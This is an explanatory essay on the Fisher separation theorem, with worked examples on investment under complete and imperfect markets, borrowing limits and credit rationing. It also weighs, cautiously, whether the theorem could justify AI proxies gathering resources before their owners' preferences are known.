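# The Fisher separation theorem as a precedent for investing without knowing the owner's preferences

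## What the theorem says and why it bears on AI

The Fisher separation theorem is a result in the economics of investment. It sets out conditions under which a firm's best choice of what to build does not depend on what its owners want to do with their money or when they want to do it. It is named after Irving Fisher, an American economist who developed the argument in three books between 1906 and 1930.

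Suppose two people own a firm. One has just retired and wants money this year, while the other draws a good salary and wants money in twenty years. The firm can put its capital into a project that pays early or one that pays late. According to the theorem, both owners will want the same project, provided that both can trade in good enough financial markets. The manager can then find that project without learning what each owner wants or weighing one owner's wishes against the other's.

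People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, have similarly proposed that an AI could gather resources for people before anyone knows what they ultimately want. Whether the Fisher separation theorem supports this proposal at all depends on the theorem's details.

### Interest, present value and a piece of land

Interest is the price of having money sooner. If the market rate is 5 per cent, $100 today exchanges for $105 a year from now, so a reliable promise of $105 next year is worth $100 today. The present value of a stream of future payments is what the stream is worth today at market prices, which is the sum of what each payment is worth today. At an interest rate of $r$, a payment of $x$ due in $t$ years is worth $x/(1+r)^t$ today.

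In *The Theory of Interest*, Fisher (1930) considered a landowner who can mine, farm or plant trees on the same land. Each use brings in money at a different pace, and Fisher valued each one at three interest rates.

| Use of the land | Yearly income | Value at 5% | Value at 4½% | Value at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | $2,000 in the first year, then $200 less each year until the mine runs out | $9,110 | $9,280 | $9,450 |
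| Farming | $450 every year, forever | $9,000 | $10,000 | $11,250 |
| Forestry | Nothing for two years, then $300, $400, and $500 a year forever | $8,820 | $9,920 | $11,300 |

At 5 per cent the mine has the highest present value, but its income falls over time. Fisher argues that a landowner who would much rather have the same sum every year should still choose the mine over the farm, and even out the income by lending. The owner lends $1,544.50 of the first year's $2,000 and lives on the other $455.50, then makes smaller loans until the eighth year. By the time the mine is exhausted, the loans have built up a fund of $9,110, which pays $455.50 a year in interest forever. The farm would have paid $450 a year. An owner who prefers forestry's slow start and higher later income can copy that pattern with the mine's income too, and ends up with $516 a year instead of $500. The retired owner who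 wants everything now can sell the right to the mine's income, which is worth more than the right to income from the farm or the forest.

The gains are small because Fisher chose numbers close together, but the logic doesn't depend on their size. Each owner's taste determines what that owner does in the loan market but doesn't affect how the land should be used.

The choice of investment does depend on the interest rate. At 4½ per cent the landowner should farm, and at 4 per cent the landowner should plant trees. Fisher also held that the rate is determined by everybody's impatience to spend and everybody's opportunities to invest. So the theorem removes one owner's preferences from the decision but leaves in the preferences of the whole market, condensed into a price. A manager who knows nothing about the owner still has to know that price. This requirement matters a good deal when the thing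 to be gathered is something other than money.

### Investment and saving

The theorem makes sense only if investment and saving are kept distinct, though everyday speech treats them as the same thing. Investment means putting resources into production now to get more later, as in digging the mine. Saving means consuming less than one could now, whether one invests the remainder or lends it. Someone who receives $2,000 and lives on $455.50 of it is saving the rest.

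Fisher deliberately excluded loans at the market rate from his definition of an investment opportunity, for two reasons. First, such a loan never changes the present value of what someone owns, because the repayments are worth exactly what the lender gave up, whereas changing the use of land or machinery usually does. Second, a society as a whole can change how it uses its capital, but it has nobody outside it to borrow from or lend to.

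*Irving Fisher's Theory of Investment*, from the HET Website, an online history of economic thought, illustrates the difference with two entrepreneurs who own identical firms and invest the same amount. One saves and consumes less than she started with, while the other borrows against the firm's future output and consumes more than he started with. An observer who saw only the firms could not tell the owners apart.

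The theorem covers only investment. How much to save, when to spend and what to buy still depend on what the owner wants. Somebody eventually has to find that out, but the theorem implies that the firm can invest in the meantime.

### What the markets have to be like

Fisher's landowner can borrow or lend any amount at the same interest rate. This assumes a frictionless market, in which anyone can trade any amount at one price without fees. Fisher also assumed what economists call price-taking, meaning that each person is too small a part of the market to move the rate and so treats it as fixed.

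Fisher called his own assumption of free and riskless borrowing and lending "violent", and he described what happens without it. Someone whose only capital is young forest, and who cannot borrow against the timber, would have to starve or give up some of the land. Such an owner, then known as "land poor", may sensibly choose a use with a lower present value because it pays this year. What these owners want, and when they want it, affects what they should do with the land, and a manager who ignored this would harm them.

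Fisher's chapter also assumes perfect foresight. When the future is uncertain, owners can differ over risk as well as timing. One owner may fear a drought that another could easily withstand, and a loan market gives the fearful owner no way to arrange for more money in dry years and less in wet ones. She needs complete markets, in which people can buy or sell a payment at any date and in any possible state of the world, such as "next year, if the rains fail". She can then take on the riskier and more valuable project and trade the risk away afterwards. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, extended Fisher's theory to uncertainty in this way. *Investment Decision under Uncertainty* (Hirshleifer, 1965) first reformulated Fisher's theory, then turned to an approach based on payments in particular states.

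With these terms in place, the theorem has two parts. If markets are complete and frictionless and everyone takes prices as given, then:

1. The firm's best investment plan is the one with the highest present value, and it is the same plan whatever the owner prefers.
2. The best plan is also the same however the firm finances it, whether out of the owner's cash or with a loan.

The proof works because a higher present value lets every owner afford more of whatever she wants. The second part follows from Fisher's point that borrowing at the market rate doesn't change present value, so it cannot turn a worse project into a better one. In *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies*, Hart (1979) restated the first part for firms with many owners as the claim that, with complete markets, the owners of a perfectly competitive firm unanimously want it to maximize profits.

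All of this assumes a manager who wants to serve the owners. The theorem describes what such a manager needs to know, but it doesn't show that any given manager wants to serve them. Economists who study agreement among owners usually deliberately separate these two problems. The survey *Shareholder Unanimity* (2025) assumes that managers know nothing the shareholders don't, which removes the problem of unfaithful managers, and covers only conflicts among shareholders.

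### From Fisher to the modern manager

Fisher introduced his theory of capital and investment in *The Nature of Capital and Income* (1906) and *The Rate of Interest* (1907). The table of contents of Fisher (1907) already divides the theory into the first, second and third approximations that he kept in 1930. In the 1930 version, the first approximation gives people fixed incomes that they can reshape only by trading. The second lets them choose among different income streams, as the landowner does. The third adds risk.

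Fisher wanted to explain interest rates and said little about how to run a company. When a firm appears in his work at all, it has a single proprietor. Hirshleifer (1958), in *On the Theory of Optimal Investment Decision*, revived Fisher's theory and turned it into a rule for investment. The firm first maximizes present value, and the owner then borrows or lends to reach the consumption she likes best. In his 1970 textbook, *Investment, Interest, and Capital*, Hirshleifer named the principle the "Separation Theorem" and stated its conditions as perfect competition and complete markets.

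*The History of Shareholder-Centered Models in Finance* (Friesen, 2026) traces how the theorem went from there to the boardroom. For most of the forty years after *The Theory of Interest* came out, the dominant view in the United States was that a company should not put its shareholders first. When Johnson & Johnson issued stock in 1943, its chief executive told the board that customers came first and steady employment at fair wages next; an adequate return to stockholders ranked fourth. According to Friesen, this view weakened partly because Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no general rule can combine many people's rankings into one coherent ranking while meeting some minimal conditions of fairness. A manager who tries to balance customers, workers and investors therefore has no neutral formula to follow. Focusing on investors doesn't solve the problem by itself because, as Eugene Fama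 and Merton Miller pointed out in a 1972 finance text, investors also differ among themselves. Fama and Miller used Fisher's result to address this. If shareholders can borrow and lend freely, the manager doesn't need to combine their preferences, since each of them is best off when the firm's market value is highest.

With the theorem, a manager could claim to serve thousands of owners by following a rule that required no knowledge of them. In a post for Econlib (2019), the economist David Henderson, who took Hirshleifer's course in 1973, found the same reasoning in a complaint by the investor Kevin O'Leary. O'Leary imagined a chief executive giving $100 million of the company's money to a charity. He objected that it was not *his* charity, and that the executive should deliver the profits and let each shareholder choose. Henderson thought this was a fine application of the theorem, except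 for O'Leary's further claim that the executive has "no right" to make the gift. Henderson seems right, because the theorem concerns what makes owners better off and doesn't address rights.

Readers of the post brought up cases where the reasoning fails. A farmer who sells all his apples at the wholesale price and buys some back at the retail price loses money by separating production from consumption. If dividends are taxed before the shareholder can give them away, a gift straight from the company may do more good. The theorem assumes there are no such frictions. Friesen makes a broader criticism. He argues that the models behind the theorem reduce what people care about to wealth and consumption, and so leave out meaningful work and the relationships people form through it, which a shareholder or worker can't buy back later with dividends. This doesn't refute the theorem, since it doesn't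 cover such goods, but it does affect how freely anyone may apply the rule. Friesen has a fair case that the rule spread through business much faster than awareness of its conditions.

### AI proxies

An AI proxy is an AI system that acquires and manages resources on behalf of a person or group. It is in a worse position than the manager with unknown shareholders, because its owners may not know their own minds either. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), which treats AI alignment as a problem of delegation, lists this difficulty first: the principal (the one who delegates) has to figure out what her goals are. Few people have done so for the next ten years, let alone for the long-run future. One response is to let the proxy start anyway. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considered whether people with AI help could gain as much influence over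 the future as an AI with other aims could. In the comments, he gave "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" as an example of the kind of wish he meant the AI to serve. He also described users who cannot tell which resources will serve their long-term goals but still want the AI to accumulate those resources. With money in place of influence, this is close to the case of Fisher's landowner, who takes the most valuable option first and decides later what to do with the proceeds. If the theorem carried over, a proxy could do much of its work before anyone had worked out what its owner wants.

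The link between Fisher's theorem and AI is an analogy. As of October 2026, no published work appears to apply the theorem by name to AI systems that gather resources for people, and its acceptance in finance does not by itself mean it applies to them. Someone would have to check each of its conditions, beginning with whether influence has anything like a market price that a proxy could use to rank its options.

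The nearest published work either uses a different theorem or applies Fisher's to a different subject. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) examines how superintelligent AI would affect the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics, under which competitive markets can reach any efficient outcome after a suitable redistribution of wealth. *Analyzing the Crowding-Out Effect of Investment Herding on Consumption* (2025) uses Fisher's theorem in a mathematical model of households that invest and consume over time. A household that decides for itself can choose its investments without regard to its consumption, as Fisher's theorem predicts. When the household leans towards copying another household's investments, the two decisions are no longer independent.

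## The proof, with two owners worked through

The proof needs only two years, one good and a loan market. Sinn (1987), in *Capital Income Taxation and Resource Allocation*, sets it on Robinson Crusoe's island. Crusoe's only food is wheat he brought from the ship, which he can eat this year or sow for next year's harvest. Castaways on neighbouring islands have different amounts of wheat and different tastes, and all the islanders lend wheat to one another at an interest rate $r$.

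Let $Y$ be the wheat Crusoe starts with, $I$ the amount he sows and $f(I)$ the harvest. Each extra sack of seed adds to the harvest, but adds less than the sack before it. If Crusoe borrows $D$ sacks, he eats $c_0$ this year and $c_1$ next year, where

$$c_0 = Y - I + D \qquad \text{and} \qquad c_1 = f(I) - (1+r)D.$$

If he lends instead, $D$ is negative.

### The two steps

Dividing next year's equation by $1+r$ and adding it to this year's makes the loan drop out:

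$$c_0 + \frac{c_1}{1+r} = Y - I + \frac{f(I)}{1+r}.$$

The left side is the present value of everything Crusoe eats. The right side is his wealth, $W$, which is the wheat he hasn't sown plus the present value of the harvest. The loan cancels because borrowing at the market rate doesn't change present value. This proves the financing part of the theorem, that what Crusoe can eat doesn't depend on whether he sows his own wheat or borrowed wheat.

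Crusoe's tastes affect only how he divides the left side between the two years. He can therefore choose $I$ before thinking about them, by making $W$ as large as possible. One more sack of seed costs a sack today and brings $f'(I)$ sacks next year, which are worth $f'(I)/(1+r)$ today. Sowing more pays as long as that is greater than one, so he should stop where

$$f'(I) = 1 + r.$$

He then chooses how much to consume in each period. The combinations of $c_0$ and $c_1$ with present value $W$ lie on a straight line, the market line, and he borrows or lends to reach the point on it that he likes best.

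No other $I$ could suit him better. Suppose he sows a different amount and ends up with a smaller wealth, $W'$. With $W$, he could still eat every combination of wheat this year and next that $W'$ allows, and he would have $W - W'$ sacks left over. So he is better off with $W$ whatever his tastes, as long as he likes having more wheat. The argument doesn't use a utility function or require anyone to know how Crusoe weighs this year against next.

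Sinn concludes that if the castaways swapped islands, the best amount of seed for each island would stay the same, even though the new owners had different preferences. The wheat an owner starts with doesn't affect this amount either, since anyone short of seed can borrow it.

### Two owners with identical fields

Suppose two castaways each have 100 sacks of wheat and a field that yields $20\sqrt{I}$ sacks when sown with $I$ sacks, and that the interest rate is 25 per cent. An extra sack of seed adds $10/\sqrt{I}$ to the harvest. Setting this equal to 1.25 gives $\sqrt{I} = 8$, so each of them should sow 64 sacks. The harvest is then 160 sacks, worth 128 today. Adding the 36 unsown sacks gives each owner a wealth of 164 sacks.

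With these numbers it is easy to see what any other choice would cost. Wealth is $100 - I + 16\sqrt{I}$, which rearranges to

$$W = 164 - (\sqrt{I} - 8)^2.$$

The squared term is the loss from sowing the wrong amount, and it is zero only at 64 sacks. Sowing all 100 sacks leaves the owner with 160.

The two owners differ in how much they care about next year. Each owner's utility is $\ln c_0 + \beta \ln c_1$, where $\beta$ is the weight on next year's food. The patient owner has $\beta = 1$ and the impatient owner has $\beta = 0.25$. On the market line, each does best where $c_1/(\beta c_0) = 1 + r$, so she eats $W/(1+\beta)$ this year and the rest, with interest, next year.

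| Sacks of wheat | Patient owner | Impatient owner |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with | 100 | 100 |
| Sows | 64 | 64 |
| Has left after sowing | 36 | 36 |
| Borrows | 46 | 95.2 |
| **Eats this year** | **82** | **131.2** |
| Harvests | 160 | 160 |
| Repays, with interest | 57.5 | 119 |
| **Eats next year** | **102.5** | **41** |

The impatient owner eats more wheat this year than she started with, yet her field has as much seed as her neighbour's. Both of them borrow, so other castaways must be lending them the wheat.

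Without a loan market, each owner can eat this year only what she doesn't sow, and next year only what she harvests. The best amount to sow becomes $100\beta/(2+\beta)$. The patient owner sows 33.3 sacks and eats 66.7 this year and 115.5 next year. The impatient owner sows 11.1 and eats 88.9 this year and 66.7 next year. A manager of either field would now have to find out the owner's $\beta$ before sowing.

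Both owners are worse off without loans. The impatient owner could have sown 64 sacks, borrowed enough to eat the same 88.9 this year, and had 93.9 next year instead of 66.7. The patient owner could likewise have eaten her 66.7 this year and had 121.7 next year instead of 115.5.

Trading also changes how much the owners value an extra sack next year. Without a loan market, the patient owner would give up a sack today only for at least 1.73 sacks next year, and the impatient owner would insist on 3. With the market, both would accept 1.25. Fisher made it a general principle that people borrow and lend until everyone's impatience, at the margin, equals the market rate. The owners still have different tastes and eat very different amounts, but they agree about the value of a slightly larger harvest, and the decision about seed depends only on that value.

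The same reasoning covers a firm with several owners. Suppose the two castaways own a single field and the 100 sacks jointly, half each. Without loans, one wants to sow 33.3 sacks and the other 11.1, so they have to bargain or vote. With loans, each owns half of the total value of 164 and bears half of any loss from sowing the wrong amount, so both want to sow 64. Grossman and Stiglitz (1977) explain in *On Value Maximization and Alternative Objectives of the Firm* that when the firm's value rises and prices stay the same, every owner's market line moves outward without changing its slope, so everyone gains.

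### More years and uncertain harvests

With more than two years, the proof needs a price for each of them. Let $p_t$ be today's price of one sack delivered in year $t$. At a constant interest rate it is $1/(1+r)^t$, but the rate may also change from year to year. Let $e_t$ be the owner's income from other sources in year $t$, and $y_t$ what the firm pays out, which is negative in years when the firm takes in more than it produces. Adding up over all the years gives

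$$\sum_t p_t c_t = \sum_t p_t e_t + \sum_t p_t y_t.$$

The firm controls only the last sum, the present value of its plan. The plan that maximizes this sum gives the owner the largest budget, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. The owner's tastes may be far more complicated now, with needs that come and go over decades, but they still affect only the left side. The manager has more to find out, because she needs a price for every year in which the plan pays or costs money.

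The proof is much the same under uncertainty. A sack delivered next year if it rains and a sack delivered next year if there is a drought count as different goods. A state price is today's price of one unit delivered only if a given state of the world occurs. Reid and Musser (1984) work through the case of two possible states in *Some Theoretical and Methodological Issues in Analyzing Investment Decisions of Farmers*. The owner's wealth is still a single sum, with each possible harvest multiplied by its state price, and the investment that maximizes this sum also maximizes the owner's utility.

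Suppose that a sack delivered in rain costs 0.3 sacks today and a sack delivered in drought costs 0.5. A certain sack is one of each and costs 0.8, which matches the interest rate of 25 per cent. The castaways can sow the old seed, which yields $20\sqrt{I}$ in any weather, or a new seed that yields $40\sqrt{I}$ in rain and only $10\sqrt{I}$ in drought. The harvest from the old seed is worth $16\sqrt{I}$ today. The harvest from the new seed is worth

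$$0.3 \times 40\sqrt{I} + 0.5 \times 10\sqrt{I} = 17\sqrt{I}.$$

The new seed is therefore better for everyone. The best amount to sow is 72.25 sacks, which raises each owner's wealth from 164 to 172.25.

The new seed is better even for an owner who dreads a bad harvest. It gives her 340 sacks in rain and 85 in drought, but she can sell 159.4 of her rain sacks in advance for 47.8 sacks today and spend these on 95.6 drought sacks. She then has 180.6 sacks next year whatever the weather. She borrows 8.25 sacks to have the same 36 on hand this year as with the old seed, and after repaying the loan she has 170.3 next year for certain, compared with 160 from the old seed. In Reid and Musser's terms, she has separated the risk in her investment from the risk in her consumption.

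If the state prices were 0.2 for rain and 0.6 for drought, the new seed would be worth only $14\sqrt{I}$, and every owner should sow the old one, even those who love to gamble. The decision depends on prices, as it does on the interest rate in Fisher's example, and not on anyone's opinion about the weather. Smith (1996), in *Fisher Separation and Project Valuation in Partially Complete Markets*, points out that when investors can hedge every risk in a project, the best production plan is independent of their beliefs as well as their preferences. An owner who is sure it will rain can bet on it by buying rain sacks at 0.3 each, so her forecast doesn't need to affect which seed she sows. The owners do have to agree about how much each seed yields in each kind of weather.

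The manager can work out the state prices even if nobody sells rain sacks and drought sacks separately, as long as there are enough different assets. If a certain sack costs 0.8, and a share that pays two sacks in rain and one in drought costs 1.1, then a rain sack must be worth 0.3 and a drought sack 0.5. Markets can therefore be complete without a separate contract for each state. According to *Shareholder Unanimity*, it is enough that investors can combine the traded assets into any pattern of payments across the states. If the castaways could trade only the certain sack, prices of 0.3 and 0.5 would fit, but so would 0.2 and 0.6, and the manager couldn't tell which seed was worth more.

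### Where the proof uses each assumption

| Assumption | Step that relies on it |
|---|---|
| The owner can borrow or lend any amount at one rate | Cancelling the loan, which leaves a single budget; with different rates for borrowers and lenders it would not cancel |
| Complete markets | Adding up harvests from different years and kinds of weather to get one figure for wealth |
| Price-taking | Comparing different values of $I$ while holding $r$ fixed |
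| The owner prefers more wealth to less, and values investment only for what it lets her consume | Concluding that a larger budget makes her better off |
| The manager knows the prices and what each plan would yield | Finding the plan with the highest present value |
| The manager does as told | Getting from the best plan to what the firm actually does |

The proof also used diminishing returns, but only so that $f'(I) = 1 + r$ would identify a single best amount of seed. Fisher's landowner had three separate uses for the land, so comparing their present values was enough.

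The proof also assumes price-taking. When one of the castaways compares sowing 64 sacks with sowing 33, she assumes that the interest rate will be 25 per cent either way. If her field were so large that borrowing seed for it raised the rate, the market line would change its slope as well as its position. The higher rate would benefit owners who planned to lend and hurt those who planned to borrow, so they could disagree about how much to sow.

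Grossman and Stiglitz give a more extreme case. A country has one carmaker, and for technical reasons its cars must be either all blue or all pink. Most people prefer blue, so the firm is worth more if it makes blue cars. A shareholder who badly wants a pink car may still vote for pink, and accept a considerable loss on his shares, because otherwise he can't buy one at any price. The firm's decision affects both how much money he has and what he can buy with it. An ordinary firm's decision doesn't limit what he can buy in this way, because he can shop elsewhere if he dislikes its products.

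The assumption that the owner prefers more wealth also excludes the amount sown from her utility. Reid and Musser, following Hirshleifer, distinguish an "invest to live" school of thought, in which people invest only so as to consume later, from a "live to invest" school, in which they want investment for its own sake. The theorem belongs to the first school. A castaway who took pride in a fully planted field might reasonably sow all 100 sacks, although this would reduce her wealth by four sacks. But the theorem doesn't require an owner to be prudent, or to have decided what she will eventually spend the wealth on.

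The proof assumes that the manager obeys. Grossman and Stiglitz describe a large literature on managers who pursue sales or their own satisfaction instead. They also report the usual reply, that if a firm falls far below its maximum value, somebody can buy it, run it differently and keep the gain. That threat may well restrain some managers, but this is a separate claim about takeovers that the proof does not support.

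### What still depends on preferences

The two castaways invest the same amount, and both fields get the right amount of seed, so the whole difference in their later wealth comes from saving. Each starts with wealth of 164 sacks. After a year, the patient owner has 102.5 sacks left and the impatient owner has 41. Suppose they continued at the same interest rate with no new fields to sow, the patient owner spending half of her wealth each year and the impatient owner four-fifths. After three years, the patient owner would have 40 sacks and the impatient owner fewer than three. To keep her wealth from shrinking, an owner would have to spend no more than a fifth of it each year.

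This limits what a manager can do without asking the owner anything. She can sow 64 sacks straight away, but somebody still has to decide what to do with the other 36 and how much to borrow. The decision can't wait, because waiting is a way of saving. If the manager puts it off by lending out all 36, her owner will have 205 sacks next year, which is a good result for an owner who wanted nothing this year. But the patient owner wanted to eat 82 sacks this year, and she can't go back and eat them, however much wheat she has next year. The same applies to an AI proxy that builds up resources until its owner knows what she wants. The theorem can support its choice of investments, but holding on to the proceeds is a decision to save, and whether that is right depends on the owner's preferences.

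Preferences also affect investment through the interest rate. In Sinn's account, the castaways' total borrowing must equal their total lending. If they want to borrow more than others will lend, the rate rises until the two are equal. At 25 per cent both of the owners above would borrow, so that rate could not last on a group of islands with only these two kinds of people. If there were many of each kind, in equal numbers, the rate would rise to about 117 per cent.

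| Who lives on the islands | Interest rate | Seed in every field |
|---|---|---|
| Only patient owners | 73% | 33.3 sacks |
| Half patient, half impatient | 117% | 21.2 sacks |
| Only impatient owners | 200% | 11.1 sacks |

The theorem holds exactly within the mixed group. Every field gets 21.2 sacks whoever owns it, and each patient owner lends 18.2 sacks to an impatient one. But if the population becomes less patient, every field gets less seed, including those whose owners' tastes haven't changed. In their lecture slides for an economics course at the University of Washington, Parks and Zivot make the general point that the more a society cares about the present, the higher its interest rate.

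## Models with borrowing limits and unequal interest rates

The castaways in the proof could borrow and lend wheat at 25 per cent. Suppose they still lend at 25 per cent but now borrow at 100 per cent, because the middleman who arranges the loans has to cover his own costs and the losses from borrowers who never repay. Each owner again has 100 sacks and a field that yields $20\sqrt{I}$.

The loan no longer cancels when the two years are added up, because borrowed and lent sacks carry different interest rates. Hirshleifer analysed this case in his 1958 paper. Juster and Shay (1964), in *A Geometrical Model for the Analysis of Consumer Investment Decisions*, largely reproduced his analysis to study how households buy cars and other durable goods. Some owners borrow, some lend, and some do neither. Juster and Shay call the last group "Shakespeareans", presumably after Polonius's advice in *Hamlet*.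 The three groups discount next year's harvest at different rates, so they sow different amounts.

### Three owners, three amounts of seed

We now add a third owner to the impatient one ($\beta = 0.25$) and the patient one ($\beta = 1$) from before. The new owner is very patient ($\beta = 4$) and gives next year's food four times the weight of this year's.

To see whether an owner will borrow or lend, start with the $100\beta/(2+\beta)$ sacks that she would sow if she could do neither.

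Without a loan, the impatient owner would sow 11.1 sacks, and would then give up three sacks next year to have one more today. She has to repay only two for each sack she borrows, so she borrows. Each extra sack she sows then means borrowing one more sack and repaying two next year. She therefore sows until the return on the last sack, $10/\sqrt{I}$, falls to 2, which happens at 25 sacks.

Without lending, the very patient owner would sow 66.7 sacks, and the last sack would add only 1.22 sacks to the harvest. She could get 1.25 by lending it, so she stops sowing at 64 sacks, where $10/\sqrt{I} = 1.25$, and lends some of the rest.

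The patient owner would sow 33.3 sacks, and the last one brings her 1.73. That is more than she could earn by lending and less than a loan would cost her, so she neither lends nor borrows.

| Sacks of wheat | Impatient ($\beta = 0.25$) | Patient ($\beta = 1$) | Very patient ($\beta = 4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sows** | **25** | **33.3** | **64** |
| Has left after sowing | 75 | 66.7 | 36 |
| Borrows or lends | Borrows 25 | Neither | Lends 3.2 |
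| Eats this year | 100 | 66.7 | 32.8 |
| Harvests | 100 | 115.5 | 160 |
| Repays or collects | Repays 50 | Neither | Collects 4 |
| Eats next year | 50 | 115.5 | 164 |
| Discount rate that gives the right amount of seed | 100% | 73% | 25% |

With a single interest rate, all three would have sown 64 sacks.

The plan with the highest present value is still the best if the manager uses the discount rate in the last row. But nobody on the islands quotes a rate of 73 per cent. It comes from the patient owner's trade-off between the two years, and a manager can calculate it only by solving her whole problem, including how much she should eat. Puu and Ruiz (2008) recount in *Investment decisions reconsidered* that economists had proposed substitutes, such as an average of the two market rates. Hirshleifer thought these economists were all mistaken to look for an investment rule that ignored consumption,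 because no such rule existed.

### Investments that suit every owner

Puu and Ruiz think the separation theorem holds in more cases than Hirshleifer allowed. Suppose a project returns 50 per cent, savings earn nothing and loans cost 25 per cent. An owner can borrow the whole cost of the project, repay the loan out of the proceeds and keep what is left. She gains without consuming less this year, so her preferences don't matter. If savings earned 75 per cent instead, nobody should take the project, since anyone with the money could do better by lending it. The decision depends on the owner's preferences only when the return lies between the two rates, as it would if savings earned 40 per cent and loans cost 60 per cent.

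On the islands, each of the first 25 sacks of seed returns at least 100 per cent, so every owner should sow them. No owner should sow more than 64, because each further sack returns less than 25 per cent. A manager who knows only the two interest rates therefore does not know whether to sow the 39 sacks in between. A smaller gap between the rates narrows this range. If loans cost 30 per cent, every owner would sow between 59.2 and 64 sacks, and the manager could do nearly as well as if the theorem held.

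The test is harder to pass when a project lasts many years. An owner may be in debt in some years and have savings in others, so the interest rate that applies to her can change from year to year. For a project with payments in ten successive years, there are 512 possible sequences of borrowing and lending rates. Puu and Ruiz prove that all owners should prefer one project to another only if it is worth more under every sequence. If it is worth more under some sequences and less under others, the choice depends on the owner's other income and when she wants to spend.

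### When nobody will lend her more

Sometimes an owner can't get a larger loan at any interest rate. Reid and Musser observe that most writers, including Hirshleifer, had treated this as less important in practice than unequal interest rates. They disagree about farmers, because farm lenders often respond to risk by limiting loan sizes.

Suppose the castaways can again borrow and lend at the same rate $r$, but can borrow only up to a fixed limit. For an owner who wants to borrow more than that, the rule for sowing becomes

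$$f'(I) = \frac{c_1}{\beta c_0} = 1 + r + \mu.$$

The premium $\mu$ measures how much she wants the extra loan. Reid and Musser derive it as the utility she would gain from a slightly higher limit, divided by the utility of an extra sack next year. The sum $r + \mu$ is her shadow interest rate, the highest rate at which she would borrow one more sack. If the limit doesn't bind, $\mu$ is zero and she follows the original rule.

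The table shows what happens at an interest rate of 25 per cent when nobody can borrow more than 20 sacks.

| Owner | Seed sown | Shadow interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, has 100 sacks now | 45.6 sacks | 48% |
| Impatient, has 100 sacks now | 18.1 sacks | 135% |
| Patient, has 40 sacks now and will receive 75 next year | 13.8 sacks | 169% |
| Patient, has 200 sacks now | 64 sacks | 25% |

The owner with 40 sacks now and 75 coming next year has the same tastes as the patient owner with 100. Her wheat is also worth the same, because at the market rate 75 sacks next year are worth 60 today. But she sows less than a third as much, because most of her wheat arrives next year and the limit stops her from borrowing against it to eat and sow now. A young doctor with high future earnings is in the same position, as is Fisher's landowner with a young forest. The limit does not affect an owner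 who is rich now and poor later, since she wants to lend.

The patient owner with 200 sacks can sow the full 64, eat 132 and lend the remaining four, so she doesn't borrow. The borrowing limit stops affecting how much an owner with her tastes sows at 152 sacks, and an impatient owner at 476. Above these amounts, extra wheat changes only what the owner eats and lends, but below them it also changes how much she sows. Researchers can detect this difference in trials of cash grants to small firms.

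Savings are useful here only if the owner is willing to spend them. Juster and Shay point out that people also keep liquid assets for emergencies, and the last few dollars of that reserve may be worth far more to them than the interest it earns. A family with some money in the bank may therefore turn down an investment that returns more than the bank pays. It has enough liquid wealth only when it could pay for the investment and still feel safe.

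Investments that can't be split up cause a further difficulty, because present value can give the wrong answer for them even at the owner's own rate. Suppose an owner with $\beta = 1$ has 100 sacks this year and 150 coming next year, and cannot borrow. She prefers whichever plan gives the larger product of the two years' food. A plough costs 50 sacks and adds 160 to next year's harvest. She should buy it, since $50 \times 310$ is more than $100 \times 150$. But buying it leaves her so short of food this year that she would trade 6.2 sacks next year for one today. At that rate the plough's 160 sacks are worth only 26 today, about half of what she paid. If the plough added only 140 sacks, she shouldn't buy it, yet at her rate without the plough, 1.5 to one, those sacks would be worth 93 today. Juster and Shay found no discount rate that solves this problem in general. The manager has to compare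 what the owner would consume over her whole life with the plough and without it.

The internal rate of return, the main rival to present value, doesn't free a manager from needing to know the owner's preferences. It is the interest rate at which a project would just break even. Cantor and Lippman (1983), in *Investment Selection with Imperfect Capital Markets*, argue that it is the better criterion when the investor faces a borrowing constraint, because it is connected to how fast a project grows in the long run. That is a good reason to use it for an owner who intends to leave everything invested for a long time. But the impatient castaway wants to eat most of her wheat this year, and a manager who pursued the fastest growth would be deciding for her how much to save.

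### Why lenders refuse

Lenders sometimes turn away borrowers who offer to pay more, whereas in most markets the price rises until everyone willing to pay it can buy. The teaching note *Equilibrium Credit Rationing* mentions two simple explanations, that interest rates may adjust slowly or that the law may cap them. If these were the only reasons, borrowing limits would be temporary, or a government could abolish them. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, showed that limits can persist without either, because borrowers know more about their plans than lenders do.

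In a simple example, a lender faces equal numbers of safe and risky borrowers, each of whom wants 10 sacks, and he can't tell them apart. A safe borrower will certainly turn the 10 sacks into 15. A risky borrower has an even chance of turning them into 20 or into nothing, in which case she repays nothing. If the lender charges 50 per cent interest, both kinds accept, and he gets back 11.25 sacks per loan on average. If he charges more, the safe borrowers drop out. The risky ones will promise up to 20 sacks, but they repay only half the time, so he gets back at most the 10 he lent, on average. He therefore does best to stay at 50 per cent, even if so many people want loans at that rate that he has to turn some away. If a borrower offers him 60 per cent, he learns that she is a risky one, because a safe borrower couldn't repay that much.

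One objection is that she could sell a share of her harvest instead of borrowing. A buyer who takes a larger share takes the same proportion from safe and risky borrowers, so he doesn't drive the safe ones away first. Stiglitz (1995), in *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing*, acknowledges later work which found that rationing would disappear from the 1981 model if entrepreneurs sold shares, but adds that other models, with different assumptions, produce rationing in the market for shares too. Reid and Musser also point out that selling shares or negotiating a partnership often costs farmers too much to be worthwhile. So although selling shares helps some owners, a manager can't assume that it will help hers.

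A lender who knew everything about a borrower's plans would still worry about collecting the debt. Suppose he could seize only a fifth of a defaulter's harvest. A field sown with 64 sacks yields 160, so he could count on recovering 32 sacks next year. At 25 per cent interest, he would lend at most 25.6 sacks today, compared with the 95.2 that the impatient owner borrowed in the frictionless market.

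Owners can borrow more easily if they have suitable collateral, which is property that the lender may take if the borrower defaults. Fisher noted in 1930 that lenders accepted some securities at a high percentage of their market value, but accepted others reluctantly and at a low percentage. He thought that people could borrow more as corporations replaced small partnerships, because lenders accepted stocks and bonds more readily than a partner's stake. Future wages are even worse collateral, since a lender can't take possession of a person. Two owners who are equally rich on paper may therefore face very different borrowing limits.

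A manager can't infer an owner's shadow interest rate from the rate that banks advertise. *Firm Heterogeneity, Internal Finance, and Credit Rationing* (1988) makes this point about loans from lenders with imperfect information. The interest rate on such loans need not reflect what credit is worth to the borrower, and some borrowers are likely to get no loan.

### What the manager has to find out

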